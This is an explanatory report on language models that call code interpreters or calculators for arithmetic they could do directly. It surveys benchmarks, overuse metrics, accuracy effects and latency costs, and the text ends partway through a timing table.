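# Unnecessary code execution by language models on problems they can solve directly

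## Code tools, direct answers and what makes a call unnecessary

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a few digits. Developers often connect these models to outside programs such as search engines, calculators and Python interpreters, which are the most flexible of the three. A model with an interpreter can write a short program, have a computer run it, and use the result as it continues writing, so it can do long calculations exactly.

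A model connected to a code tool can either use it or answer directly on every question. Models with an interpreter often write programs for sums and counts that they would get right in text, such as adding 17 and 25. A tool call is a structured request from the model to an outside program, whose result is added to the text the model continues from. A code tool runs code that the model has written and returns the output. Answering directly means solving the problem in the model's own text without a tool call, with or without written reasoning. An unnecessary call is a tool call on a question that the same model answers correctly without the tool. Tool overuse is a tendency to make such calls, while underuse is skipping a call that would have helped.

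### How a model runs code

Software around the model first places a description of the tool in the model's context, the text that each new token depends on. In *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026), for example, the tool is named `code_interpreter` and takes a single input, a string of Python. The description recommends it for exact calculation, symbolic mathematics and verification. Recommending it for verification in effect encourages the model to check answers it already has.

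To use the tool, the model writes the tool's name and the code in a fixed format. The surrounding software detects the finished request, stops generation and runs the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a faulty program can do little damage. The software then adds the output to the context, which already contains the question and the code, and the model resumes writing. This cycle can repeat several times before the model gives a final answer. Researchers use the term "tool-integrated reasoning" for this pattern of written steps alternating with calls and their results.

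The details vary by system. One of the mathematics prompts in *COEVO* (2026) allows at most one call per turn, and the tool returns only what the code prints. Each run starts from a blank state, so variables from one call don't exist in the next. If the code doesn't print its result, the model gets nothing back and has to call again.

A model can work out 235 × 48 in text by splitting 48 into 40 and 8, writing 235 × 40 = 9,400 and 235 × 8 = 1,880, and adding the two to get 11,280. To use Python instead, it writes a request containing `print(235 * 48)`, generation stops, the sandbox returns 11280, and the model gives that number as the answer. This saves the model from doing the multiplication, but it has to copy both numbers correctly, write valid code in the right format and carry the output over into its reply. For a product this small, the call seems to have no clear benefit, provided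 the model gets the answer right in text.

### Why developers gave models calculators

Many models get multiplication wrong when they have no room for written working. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplication problems with a bare prompt and a limit of ten output tokens, too few to show any working. Google's Gemma-4-E2B correctly answered 40% of two-digit by two-digit problems, 18% of two-digit by three-digit problems (such as 48 × 235) and 0.8% of three-digit by four-digit problems. Accuracy also fell as the number of carries increased (40 × 22 involves none, 99 × 55 involves three). The wrong answers were often close. Those from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B missed by 1.1% on average, which is accurate enough for an estimate but not for an invoice.

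These are very small models working without scratch paper. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested eight of the strongest models of the time, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 among them, on numbers of up to 15 significant digits. Addition was close to solved. Multiplication and division went badly for models that wrote little or no reasoning: none scored above 60% on a measure that roughly gives the share of digits correct before the first error. Models that reasoned at length did much better, but they spent between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. An interpreter does the same multiplication in one short line. (The researchers could not rule out that some proprietary models used a hidden calculator, so they treat those scores as upper bounds.)

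Long multiplication is hard for language models partly because of how they split numbers into tokens. Bolton and colleagues note that Llama 3 models store a number of up to three digits as one token, while Qwen models use a separate token for each digit. The model therefore receives a long number in chunks that may not line up with the columns of schoolbook multiplication. It also writes its answer from left to right, although carries run from right to left. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) summarises earlier controlled tests as showing that accuracy drops quickly as numbers get longer and carries accumulate, and that a small change in the numbers can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

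Tokens also make letter counting awkward. A word such as "strawberry" may reach the model as two or three tokens, and the model receives each token as a unit, without its spelling. To count the r's, the model must have learned how each token is spelled, and it does best when it writes the letters out one by one and tallies them. Python handles the word as a string of characters, so `"strawberry".count("r")` returns 3. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (February 2026) still listed reliable counting among the unsolved weaknesses of language models, though much of the research it cites dates from 2023 to 2025 and the best models have improved since.

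### From Toolformer to training by reward

An early and influential answer to these weaknesses was *Toolformer* (2023), in which Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues at Meta trained a model of 6.7 billion parameters to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. The model produced most of its own training data. It proposed places in ordinary web text where a call might go, and the researchers executed the proposed calls and kept only those whose results made the following words easier to predict.

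The test compares two losses. A loss here measures how improbable the model found the words that actually came next, with nearly all the weight on the first few tokens after the call. L⁺ is the loss when the model sees the call together with its result. L⁻ is the loss without that help: the lower of the loss with no call at all and the loss with the call but no result. The researchers kept a call only if

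L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold they chose for each tool. In one of their examples a sentence states that 400 out of 1,400 participants passed a test and then gives the percentage. With the calculator's 0.29 in front of it, "29%" becomes much easier to predict, so the call stays. The filter was severe on calculator calls: 3,680 training examples survived at a threshold of 0.5, and 138 at a threshold of 2.

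Toolformer's training data thus contained calls only where the result helped the model predict the words that followed. However, the test didn't account for whether the model could have reached the number through a few lines of written working, so a product like 235 × 48 could pass the filter even if the model could work it out that way. The researchers also made the finished system call more readily by letting it start a call whenever the token that opens one was among the ten most likely next tokens. They capped it at one call per input to keep it from calling in a loop.

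Much of the training for tool use now relies on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a mainstream way to improve tool-integrated reasoning. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check. Each complete attempt is a rollout, which may contain any mixture of written reasoning and calls. A checker compares the final answers with the known ones, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that text like that in the successful rollouts becomes more likely. Nobody has to write out worked solutions, and the model can find combinations of reasoning and code that no human example contained. The simplest version uses an outcome-only reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. It has no equivalent of Toolformer's filter, so a rollout that finds 11,280 through Python gets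 the same reward as one that finds it in text.

### Where the boundary lies

There is no general list of problems that are too easy to need a tool. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces When2Tool, a benchmark built around this difficulty. Its calculator tasks range from sums like 20 + 20, through expressions like (810 × 87) − 85 + 178, to products of numbers between a billion and a trillion, where the exact answer can have 23 digits. The paper is inconsistent about which problems are easy. Its main text gives 235 × 48 as an easy problem, but its appendix rates multiplication with three-digit numbers as medium difficulty.

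Sun and colleagues checked the labels by running six models on all the tasks without tools. The figures below give the percentage of test tasks each model answered correctly. They cover all 18 task types, including recalling facts and tracing code as well as arithmetic. Some of the hard tasks ask about invented facts that no model could know.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.0 | 25.2 | 6.3 |
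| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 74.4 | 61.2 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.9 | 58.1 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.8 | 69.1 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.8 | 48.9 | 9.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.7 | 63.7 | 20.6 |

Running a particular model on a particular question without the tool is a much better test of whether a call is unnecessary than the question's difficulty label. The smallest model fails almost two thirds of the "easy" tasks, so for that model a call would not be unnecessary on most of them. The largest Qwen model passes more than two thirds of the medium ones. Size alone doesn't predict which tasks a model can solve either, since a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters roughly matches a Llama model with 70 billion.

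Nearly every model needs help with very long numbers. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models to square numbers of 4 to 40 digits, 22 on average, and found that most of the open models failed almost all of them unaided. However, the experiment limited each response to 512 tokens, while Kreitner and colleagues saw reasoning models spend thousands on one long calculation. With a higher limit, a stronger model might have computed some of those squares. Whether a model can answer directly depends on how much it may write, as well as on the model and the numbers.

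### Need, utility and cost

Wu and colleagues split the decision to call a tool into three questions. The first is whether the model needs the tool. They test this by running the model on each problem without the tool, and they count the tool as needed when the score falls below an acceptable level. For arithmetic, that means a wrong answer.

Utility is the change in score that the tool brings. If s₀ is the model's score on a question without the tool and s₁ its score when it has to use the tool, then

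utility = s₁ − s₀.

With answers that are either right (1) or wrong (0), utility can be 1, 0 or −1. A model that scores 1 without the tool doesn't need it, so the utility of a call can only be 0 or −1. For example, a model that can solve 235 × 48 directly might mistakenly run `235 * 84` in the interpreter. If it answers with the output, 19,740, it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

A model can need a tool and still not benefit from it. Llama3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, got all 1,000 of the large squares wrong on its own and still got them all wrong with a calculator. The calculator was free and exact, and other models solved almost all of the same problems with it. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to how the model called the tool or used its output. The calls were useless, but they were not unnecessary in the sense defined above, because the model could not solve the problems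 without help.

Affordability, the third question, is whether the gain from a call justifies the money, time or computing it uses. If a user can pay for only a limited number of calls, the best plan is to use them on the questions with the largest gains.

A fair objection to judging calls this way is that need and utility are measured by running the same question with and without the tool, and a model in use cannot see both outcomes before it decides. Wu and colleagues accordingly treat calling exactly when utility is positive as an upper limit that requires hindsight. A call that only confirms a correct answer is not necessarily wasted. Suppose a model gets a multiplication right in 19 attempts out of 20, and the tool never fails. A call then raises the expected score by 0.05, even though it usually changes nothing. Whether that gain justifies the call depends on the resources the call uses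 and how serious an error would be, so the answer differs between a homework exercise and a drug dose.

### Measuring unnecessary calls

Models answer with some randomness, so one attempt is weak evidence of what a model can do. Researchers therefore report avg@k, the share of correct answers over k independent attempts at the same question. Zeng and colleagues class a question as simple for a model if its avg@8 without tools is at least 0.5. This standard is generous, since a model at the threshold still fails half the time and could reasonably use help. It is also noisy, because the standard error of avg@8 is about 0.18 for a question that the model truly solves half the time. They also ran 1,024 attempts per question, which reduces that error to under 0.02 and makes it possible to identify questions that a model almost never gets wrong.

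Avg@k differs from the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, give that chance as 1 − (1 − a)ᴷ for K independent attempts, each with success rate a. At a = 0.3, at least one of eight attempts is correct about 94% of the time. Someone who treated one success in eight as proof that a model can solve a problem would label many sensible calls unnecessary.

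For a whole test set, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, define a tool overuse rate:

O = α · β

Here α is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly without tools, and β is the share of those questions on which it makes at least one call when it has the choice. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, the model can solve 900 directly, and it makes a call on 500 of those 900. Then α = 0.9, β = 500/900 ≈ 0.56 and O = 0.5, so the model makes an unnecessary call on half of all the questions. Qian and colleagues measured a rate above one half for Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school word problems.

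The rate can make weak models look better than they are. A model that solves only 300 of the 1,000 questions directly and makes a call on every one of them gets O = 0.3, lower than the first model's 0.5, even though it never skips a call it could do without. Comparisons between models of different strength should therefore report β as well. The rate also counts a question the same whether the model makes one needless call on it or six.

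Zeng and colleagues distinguish redundant calls, where the model uses a tool for work it could have done itself, from irrelevant ones, where the tool has no bearing on the problem. Using Python for 235 × 48 is redundant if the model can multiply the numbers in text. Calling a weather service for the same problem is irrelevant whether or not the model can do the multiplication. Researchers test for redundancy by removing a suitable tool and checking whether the model still succeeds. To test for irrelevance, they offer the model only unsuitable tools and count how often it calls one.

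Tool productivity measures efficiency as the number of correct answers divided by the number of tool calls over a test set. A model that gets 920 questions right with 1,150 calls has a productivity of 0.8. If it gets the same 920 right with only 460 calls, its productivity rises to 2. But productivity can also rise when accuracy falls. With 300 calls and 900 correct answers it would be 3, even though the 20 lost answers might be the long multiplications for which the model needed the tool.

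## Comparing the same questions with and without the tool

The most direct way to find unnecessary calls is to give a model the same questions twice, once without the tool and once with the choice of using it. Some researchers add a third run in which the model must use the tool, to measure how the calls affect accuracy. Four research groups have published comparisons like these since 2025, and all four found that models often call tools they don't need. The two groups that measured the effect on accuracy in most detail disagree about whether the extra calls cause wrong answers.

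### Unnecessary calls on school mathematics

GSM8K is a widely used collection of grade-school word problems, most of which take a few steps of simple arithmetic. Its test set has 1,319 questions. Qian and colleagues used it to test two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each model answered the questions in written reasoning, then again with tools it could choose whether to use. Both models overused tools, with Llama's overuse rate above 50%, and with the tool they got some questions wrong that they could answer directly.

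The same researchers gave 50 GSM8K questions that need no tools to XAgent and AgentGPT, two early systems that let a GPT model plan and act in a loop. Both systems were told to use tools only when necessary. XAgent still ran Python 7 times and used its file system 35 times, partly to save results unnecessarily. AgentGPT ran Python 16 times, once after it had already produced the answer. The extra steps also made both systems much slower than a plain GPT model. Both systems and their models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

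Zeng and colleagues repeated the comparison with 16 models, several of them much stronger. For each model, they classed a GSM8K question as simple if the model answered it correctly in at least four of eight attempts without tools, and as complex otherwise. The model then made eight more attempts at each question with a Python interpreter that it could use or ignore. The table shows results for eight of the models. Scores are percentages of correct answers, first without the interpreter and then with it available. The last column is the average of the two groups, weighted by their size.

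| Model | Calls per simple question | Simple questions | Complex questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 99.3 → 95.0 | 11.2 → 17.0 | 95.3 → 91.5 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.86 | 98.0 → 86.5 | 11.9 → 62.9 | 85.2 → 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.98 | 99.3 → 94.2 | 9.0 → 20.1 | 96.3 → 91.8 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.09 | 95.2 → 90.2 | 26.1 → 54.5 | 89.2 → 87.2 |
| ReTool-32B | 3.09 | 98.1 → 91.8 | 13.0 → 12.2 | 94.9 → 88.8 |
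| SimpleTIR-7B | 1.20 | 89.9 → 96.9 | 19.3 → 52.7 | 82.0 → 92.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 99.2 → 97.6 | 8.1 → 10.3 | 96.1 → 94.6 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.70 | 88.6 → 39.4 | 23.2 → 8.9 | 77.3 → 34.2 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 made about one call per simple question, although it answered those questions correctly in 99% of its attempts without the tool. ReTool-32B, whose developers used reinforcement learning to teach it to mix Python with written reasoning, made about three calls per question. GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.6 made about one call for every ten simple questions, so not all strong models heavily overuse the tool.

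The models also called Python almost as often on simple questions as on complex ones. The six models that Zeng and colleagues accessed through commercial interfaces averaged 0.53 calls on simple questions and 0.58 on complex ones. Ordinary open models averaged 0.86 and 0.93. The gap would be much wider if the models called Python mainly when they needed it.

With the interpreter available, accuracy on simple questions fell by an average of 6.8 points for the commercial models, 3.3 points for models trained by reinforcement learning to use tools, and 14.5 points for the open models. On complex questions, it rose by an average of 29.6, 10.8 and 1.5 points, respectively. Zeng and colleagues conclude that tools improve accuracy on hard problems and reduce it on easy ones. However, the way they sorted the questions would produce some of this pattern even if the tool had no effect.

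### How the sorting distorts the scores

Zeng and colleagues describe only one set of attempts without tools, so they appear to have used the same attempts both to sort the questions and to calculate the no-tool scores. If so, questions on which the model was lucky tended to land in the simple group with scores that were too high, and unlucky ones in the complex group with scores that were too low.

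If a model solves a question exactly half the time, the question has a 64% chance of being placed in the simple group after eight attempts. Its recorded score averages 61% when it is placed there and 31% when it is placed in the complex group. Eight new attempts under the same conditions would average 50% in either case, so a tool with no effect would seem to lower scores by 11 points on the simple questions and raise them by 19 on the complex ones. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The effect is much smaller for questions that a model nearly always gets right, which make up most of GSM8K for the stronger models.

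Combining the two groups removes the distortion, because every question then counts whichever group it fell into. Of the 15 models for which the paper gives group sizes, 13 still scored lower with the interpreter available. Their overall losses range from 1.2 points for Qwen2.5-32B to 43 points for Llama3.2-3B, with GPT-5.2 losing 3.8. Regression to the mean can't explain these losses, but it may well have inflated the contrast between simple and complex questions. Gemini 3, for example, lost 11.5 points on simple questions and only 2.2 points overall, although a real improvement on its 196 complex questions probably accounts for much of the difference.

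Only SimpleTIR-7B and Claude Haiku 4.5 improved overall with the tool. SimpleTIR gained 10 points, possibly because its developers removed attempts with empty or useless turns from its training. Claude's gain of 33 points is hard to trust because it scored only 36% without the tool, while Llama3.2-3B, a far weaker model, scored 77% without tools on the same questions. Claude's low score is more likely due to a fault in the test, such as a failure to read its answers correctly, than to poor arithmetic.

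Some of the changes are also too large for the calls alone to have caused them. GLM-4.6 made 0.10 calls per complex question, so at most one attempt in ten contained a call, but its score on those questions rose by 28 points. Even if every call had turned a wrong answer into a right one, at least 18 points would have to come from something else, such as regression to the mean or the different prompt.

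The same reasoning applies to losses. GPT-5.2 made 0.10 calls per simple question and lost 4.3 points. The calls could explain the whole loss only if more than 40% of the attempts with a call went wrong, on questions the model otherwise gets right 99% of the time. It seems more likely that merely offering the tool changed how the model answered, or that the test software handled the two conditions differently.

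Zeng and colleagues also ran an analysis that largely avoids the sorting problem. They pooled GSM8K with 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students, and grouped the questions by success rate over 1,024 attempts without tools. With that many attempts, luck has little effect on the rates. They then compared these rates with the scores from eight attempts with the tool.

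Qwen3-8B did worse with the interpreter on questions it solved more than about 80% of the time unaided, and gained most on those it solved 20% to 40% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama3.2-3B did worse with the interpreter at every level of difficulty. So some models do perform worse on easy questions when they have the interpreter, at least in this test set-up.

The call counts are less certain than the accuracy pattern. Qwen3-8B made 2.2 calls per question in the range where it was right more than 90% of the time. In the main GSM8K comparison, which consists mostly of questions in that range, it made 0.56 calls per simple question. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

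### Calls on tasks of graded difficulty

GSM8K contains few questions that a strong model really needs help with. Sun and colleagues designed When2Tool to include both kinds of task in known proportions. Each of its 18 task types belongs to one of three categories:

- In computing tasks, the model knows the operation, and the numbers may be too large for it. Examples are arithmetic, statistics, determinants and prime factors.
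- In knowledge tasks, the answer may or may not be something the model learned in training, from the capital of France to the date of a fictional treaty.
- In execution tasks, the model has all the information, but following the steps may be error-prone. It might have to predict the output of a program or find a gap among 15 meetings.

Fifteen of the task types need at most one step of tool use, except for a document search that takes two calls. The other three chain three steps, each using the previous result. Every type has 50 test tasks at each of three difficulty levels (easy, medium and hard), so there are 750 single-step tasks per level. The tools run locally and, as with ordinary software, the model has to supply correctly formatted inputs and find the answer in the output. A program checks the final answers.

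Given a prompt that neither encouraged nor discouraged tool calls, all the models tested made roughly one to two calls per single-step task. Llama-3.3-70B called tools slightly more often on the 750 easy tasks (1,482 calls, or 1.98 per task) than on the 1,500 medium and hard ones (2,895 calls, or 1.93 per task). Across all 2,250 tasks, it made about twice as many calls as Qwen3-14B (4,377 against 2,211) but got fewer tasks right (83% against 94%).

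Some of the 1,482 calls were necessary, because Llama-3.3-70B fails about a quarter of the easy tasks without tools. If it made calls at the same rate on the tasks it could and couldn't solve without them, roughly 1,100 of the calls were on tasks it could solve. Only five of the fifteen single-step task types involve calculation, so the count doesn't specifically measure needless arithmetic. Some tasks also include minor helper tools, such as one that clears the calculator's stored result, and calls to these can add to a model's total.

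Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on the easy tasks, but most were probably justified, since it solves only 37% of the tasks without the tool.

### Optional and compulsory use of a calculator

Wu and colleagues ran all three conditions: no tool, compulsory use of the tool, and free choice. In their arithmetic experiments the tool was a calculator, and they tested seven models on three sets of questions:

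- GSM-Hard has 1,319 word problems made from GSM8K by replacing the small numbers with large ones. In one, a robe takes 2,287,720 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white fibre.
- The multiplication set has 1,000 products of several numbers with up to four digits each, such as 635 × 270 × 229 × 850 × 13.
- The squares set consists of the 1,000 squares of long numbers described earlier.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model had no tool, when it had to use the tool, and when it could choose, in that order. The number in brackets is the percentage of questions on which the model called the tool when it could choose.

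| Model | GSM-Hard | Multiplication | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72 / 75 / 73 (29) | 99 / 100 / 100 (66) | 81 / 100 / 100 (100) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66 / 64 / 65 (31) | 90 / 100 / 100 (61) | 11 / 100 / 99 (97) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 62 / 57 / 61 (63) | 42 / 100 / 100 (97) | 1 / 100 / 100 (100) |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 60 / 56 / 59 (56) | 78 / 100 / 100 (100) | 0 / 95 / 95 (100) |
| Gemma3-27B | 59 / 55 / 56 (94) | 42 / 100 / 100 (100) | 1 / 100 / 100 (100) |
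| Mistral3.1-24B | 52 / 28 / 51 (5) | 31 / 29 / 29 (11) | 0 / 66 / 35 (56) |
| Llama3.2-3B | 18 / 2 / 2 (97) | 17 / 0 / 0 (100) | 0 / 0 / 0 (100) |

These figures give a minimum rate of overuse. GPT-5.5 solved 99% of the multiplications without the calculator, but used the calculator on 66% when it had the choice. Only 1% of the questions needed a call, so the model made unnecessary calls on at least 65%. By the same reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, made unnecessary calls on at least 51% of the multiplications.

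Qwen3-30B-Instruct and Gemma3-27B used the calculator on every multiplication. Their overuse rates differ (78% and 42%, respectively) only because Qwen could solve more of the questions without it. Gemma's prompt included an instruction to use tools only when it needed outside information.

GPT-5.5 called the calculator on 29% of the GSM-Hard questions, a much smaller share than on the multiplications. An efficient policy would call it more often on GSM-Hard, because without the calculator GPT-5.5 gets 28% of those questions wrong and only 1% of the multiplications. The model seems to call the calculator on bare multiplications because of their form alone.

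GPT-5.5's score of 81% on squares without the tool may be wrong. The paper gives an ideal call rate of 100% for that model and task, but a model that scores 81% needs help with only 19% of the questions, so one of the two numbers is probably an error.

### Why calls spoil some answers and leave others alone

When required to use the calculator, five of the seven models still solved essentially all the multiplication problems they could solve without it. Zeng and colleagues, by contrast, found that nearly every model scored lower on simple questions. One difference between the experiments is that GSM8K consists of word problems, while the multiplication set contains only bare products.

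Wu and colleagues tested the same models with the same calculator on both GSM-Hard and plain multiplication. They report the best score each model could reach by choosing, for each question, whether to use the calculator. Subtracting the compulsory-use score from that figure gives the share of questions that the model got right without the calculator but wrong when it had to use it. On GSM-Hard, this share was about 6% for GPT-OSS-120B, 10% for Qwen3-30B-Instruct, 12% for Gemma3-27B and 13% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. On plain multiplication, it rounded to zero for all four models.

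Setting up a word problem is therefore a large part of the explanation. For 635 × 270, the model only has to copy the expression into the calculator. For the robe problem, it has to work out that the total is 2,287,720 + 2,287,720 ÷ 2. If it enters only the division, the calculator returns the correct quotient, which isn't the total. A model that solves the problem in text can write out each step and may notice that it has left out the blue fibre. In Wu and colleagues' procedure, the model calls the calculator before it writes the final response, so it has less opportunity to work out the plan in writing first.

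The shares of answers that became wrong with the calculator overstate the harm, though, because other answers became right. These were about 4% of the questions for GPT-OSS-120B and 8% for Gemma3-27B. Changing a prompt usually flips some answers in both directions, and without a second no-tool run it's impossible to know how many of these flips were related to the calculator. The net change is a safer measure. For these four models, accuracy fell by 2 to 5 points when they had to use the calculator and by 1 to 3 points when using it was optional, and one point on GSM-Hard is only 13 questions.

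GPT-5.5 scored 3 points higher when it had to use the calculator, which turned only about 1% of its answers from right to wrong. Its best possible score on GSM-Hard was still only 76%. The calculator handles the arithmetic and the underlying problems are at school level, so this ceiling suggests that some of the altered questions or their official answers are faulty, or that the 512-token limit cut some responses short.

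Weak models have a more basic problem with calling the tool and using its output. When Llama3.2-3B had to use the tool, 166 of its correct multiplications became wrong and none of its wrong ones became correct. On GSM-Hard, 219 answers became wrong and 10 became correct. Mistral3.1-24B also got some multiplications wrong that it had gotten right without the tool, and its GSM-Hard score fell by almost half. The largest losses that Zeng and colleagues report are also in the Llama family, where Llama3.2-3B lost 49 points on simple questions and Llama-3.1-8B lost 28. Badly formed calls or misread results can explain losses this large, but they are a poor explanation for the results of GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek-V3.2.

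Zeng and colleagues attribute the losses to the call and its output, which they say add text without useful information and so interfere with the model's reasoning. If this were enough to cause errors, it should also have caused some on the plain multiplications, where the model also saw a tool description, a call and a result, but five models made no such errors there. Zeng and colleagues' figures also don't show the losses growing with the number of calls. Qwen2.5-32B made 1.47 calls per simple question and lost 1.5 points, while GLM-4.6 made 0.09 and lost 5.0.

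Misleading context can make a model's answers worse, as Wu and colleagues' web search experiments illustrate. GPT-OSS-120B wrote short descriptions of 500 named things, with and without search results. Of the 150 descriptions that scored high for factual accuracy without search, 48 scored lower with it. Some decline is expected in a group selected for its high scores, for the same reason as in Zeng and colleagues' simple group. Without search, the model described "Sky Blue" as a colour, and every claim it made was correct. The search results were mostly about Coventry City, a football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and the description based on them scored 0.58 out of 1. A calculator returns a single number, so it is much less likely to cause this kind of confusion.

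Results from competition mathematics and science questions fit this account. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested two Qwen3 models with and without tools that included web search, Python and a file reader. On GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, the tools lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 44.9% to 39.9% and the 32-billion-parameter model's from 53.5% to 47.0%. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the scores rose from 18.3% to 20.0% and from 21.7% to 28.3%, respectively. With extended reasoning switched on, the tools still lowered both GPQA scores, while the AIME score rose for the smaller model and stayed level for the larger one. Żywot and colleagues attribute the GPQA losses to retrieved material overriding the models' existing knowledge. Since the models had all the tools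 at once, the experiment can't isolate the effect of Python.

Zeng and colleagues' own AIME results are much worse for the tool. With the tool, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 52.3% on the 50 problems that were simple for it, with an average of 1.33 calls per problem. It is hard to see how access to Python could cause such a large drop. The researchers removed problems affected by failures of the commercial interfaces, but technical faults may also have contributed to the remaining losses. Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B, which the researchers could run themselves, lost no accuracy on their simple AIME problems.

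These results suggest that an unnecessary calculator call probably does a capable model little harm on plain arithmetic. Mid-sized models could plausibly lose a few points on word problems. The larger losses come either from models that use tools badly or from tests where the calls can't have caused a change that large.

### Calls that models should have made

The same experiments also found underuse, sometimes in models that overuse tools elsewhere. Mistral3.1-24B couldn't compute the long squares without help, and the calculator would have corrected 656 of the 1,000. When it had the choice, it made no call on 305 of those 656, so it scored 35%, compared with 66% when it had to use the calculator. It also made 204 calls on squares where the calculator brought no improvement.

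GPT-5.5 also missed useful calls, though it had less to gain from them. The calculator could have corrected about 4% of its GSM-Hard answers, but its score rose by only 1 point when calls were optional. On the multiplications, where it hardly needed help, it called the calculator on two thirds of the questions. Reducing its calls overall would therefore address the unnecessary calls on the multiplications but not the missed ones on GSM-Hard.

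Skipping a call can also make sense for a model that uses the tool badly. Mistral3.1-24B called the calculator on only 5% of the GSM-Hard questions and scored 51%. Requiring it to use the calculator would have lowered its score to 28%. The calls could have corrected about 5% of its answers, but they would have turned far more correct answers into wrong ones.

In When2Tool, Llama-3.3-70B went from overusing tools to underusing them when the tasks became longer. It made about two calls on each easy single-step task but only 985 calls on 450 three-step chains, or 2.2 per chain, and it got 62% of the chains right. When an instruction made tool use compulsory, it made 1,243 calls and got 78% right. This gain in accuracy is evidence that the model had been skipping calls it needed. The average of 2.2 calls per chain is weaker evidence, because a third of the chains were easy enough that a good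 model might need no tools.

Zeng and colleagues found a similar failure on hard questions. On questions that Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 solved less than 20% of the time without the tool, both models often didn't call it. The researchers suggest that the models wrongly took their first answer to be correct.

### Counting and newer models

Evidence on counting letters or objects is thin, because none of these comparisons tests either separately. When2Tool has a task type called CountingEnv, but its questions are about combinations and permutations, such as the number of ways to choose 2 items from 5. The nearest equivalent is an easy program-tracing task that asks for the output of `print(len('hello'))`, but Sun and colleagues do not report calls separately for such questions. The arithmetic results may not apply to counting letters, because a model often has to spell out the word first.

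Measurements on the newest models are also scarce. The most recent model in these experiments is GPT-5.5, in a version dated 23 April 2026. It differs from the older and smaller models mainly in that the calculator did little harm to its answers. It still called the calculator for most of the multiplications it could do unaided.

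## What an unnecessary call costs in time, computing and quality of reasoning

An unnecessary call takes time and computing even when it doesn't change the answer. For a small sum, most of this overhead comes from the pause while the code runs and from how the server handles the model's stored work during that pause.

### What happens during one call

A language model handles a request in two phases. In the prefill phase, the hardware processes all the tokens already in the context in parallel. In the decode phase, the model writes new tokens one at a time. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so the server stores intermediate results for them in memory, in what is called the key-value cache, and reads them at each step. Without the cache, the server would have to process the whole context again for every new token.

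To make a call, the model first has to decode extra tokens for the tool's name and the code, in the required format. It then stops, and the server must either keep the cache or delete it. Keeping it too long wastes memory that other requests could use, but deleting it too early means rebuilding it when the result arrives. *SAGA* (2026), a scheduling system for clusters of graphics processors, and *Continuum* (2025) both manage this trade-off with a time limit based on how long each tool has taken in the past. A one-line sum finishes quickly, so the cache should usually survive under such a policy. Simpler policies do worse, and *CacheWise* (2026), which studied coding agents, found that servers often evict a cache that the same session needs for its next request and then have to recompute it.

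Starting a sandbox to run the code also takes time. Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this delay in *Readie*. Restoring a saved snapshot of a running sandbox took about 0.32 seconds, plus 0.003 seconds for each megabyte of memory it held. Loading a large Python package from precompiled files took 1.0 to 2.8 seconds. The slowest start took 17.4 seconds, on a machine that had no copy of the sandbox's files. Downloading and unpacking three large packages took 15 of those seconds. A sum needs no packages, so these longer delays arise only if the developer has put large packages in the sandbox for other work.

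*SpecBox* (2026) attributes most of the delay to the fact that common agent software starts preparing the sandbox only after the model has finished writing its request. Preparing the sandbox that will probably be needed while the model is still writing would remove much of the wait.

The request and the result may also have to travel over a network. *ToolCaching* (2026) notes that running the tool can account for most of the response time, especially when the tool is a remote service. Some providers shorten the trip by running the code themselves. According to Anthropic's *Code execution tool* documentation, its servers run the code within the same request, in a new container (an isolated environment) unless the developer reuses an old one. Anthropic bills at least five minutes of execution time, at $0.05 an hour after 1,550 free hours a month, and waives the charge when the request also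 includes its current web search or web fetch tools. A needless run in a new container therefore costs at most about 0.4 cents, plus the charge for tokens.

### A budget for 235 × 48

The table below estimates the time for 235 × 48 in text and through Python. Only the sandbox time is based on a measurement, the 0.32 seconds from Sivaraman and colleagues. The other figures are assumptions:

- The context is 2,000 tokens long, including the tool description.
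- The server processes 10,000 existing tokens a second and writes 50 new ones a second.
- The written solution takes 40 tokens. The code request takes 45, its result 15 and the final reply another 15.
- The network round trip takes 0.1 seconds, and running the code takes almost no time.

| Step | In text | Code, cache kept | Code, cache evicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process the context | 0.20 s | 0.20 s | 0.20 s |
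| Write the solution or the request | 0.80 s | 0.90 s | 0.90 s |
| Network round trip | – | 0.10 s | 0.10 s |
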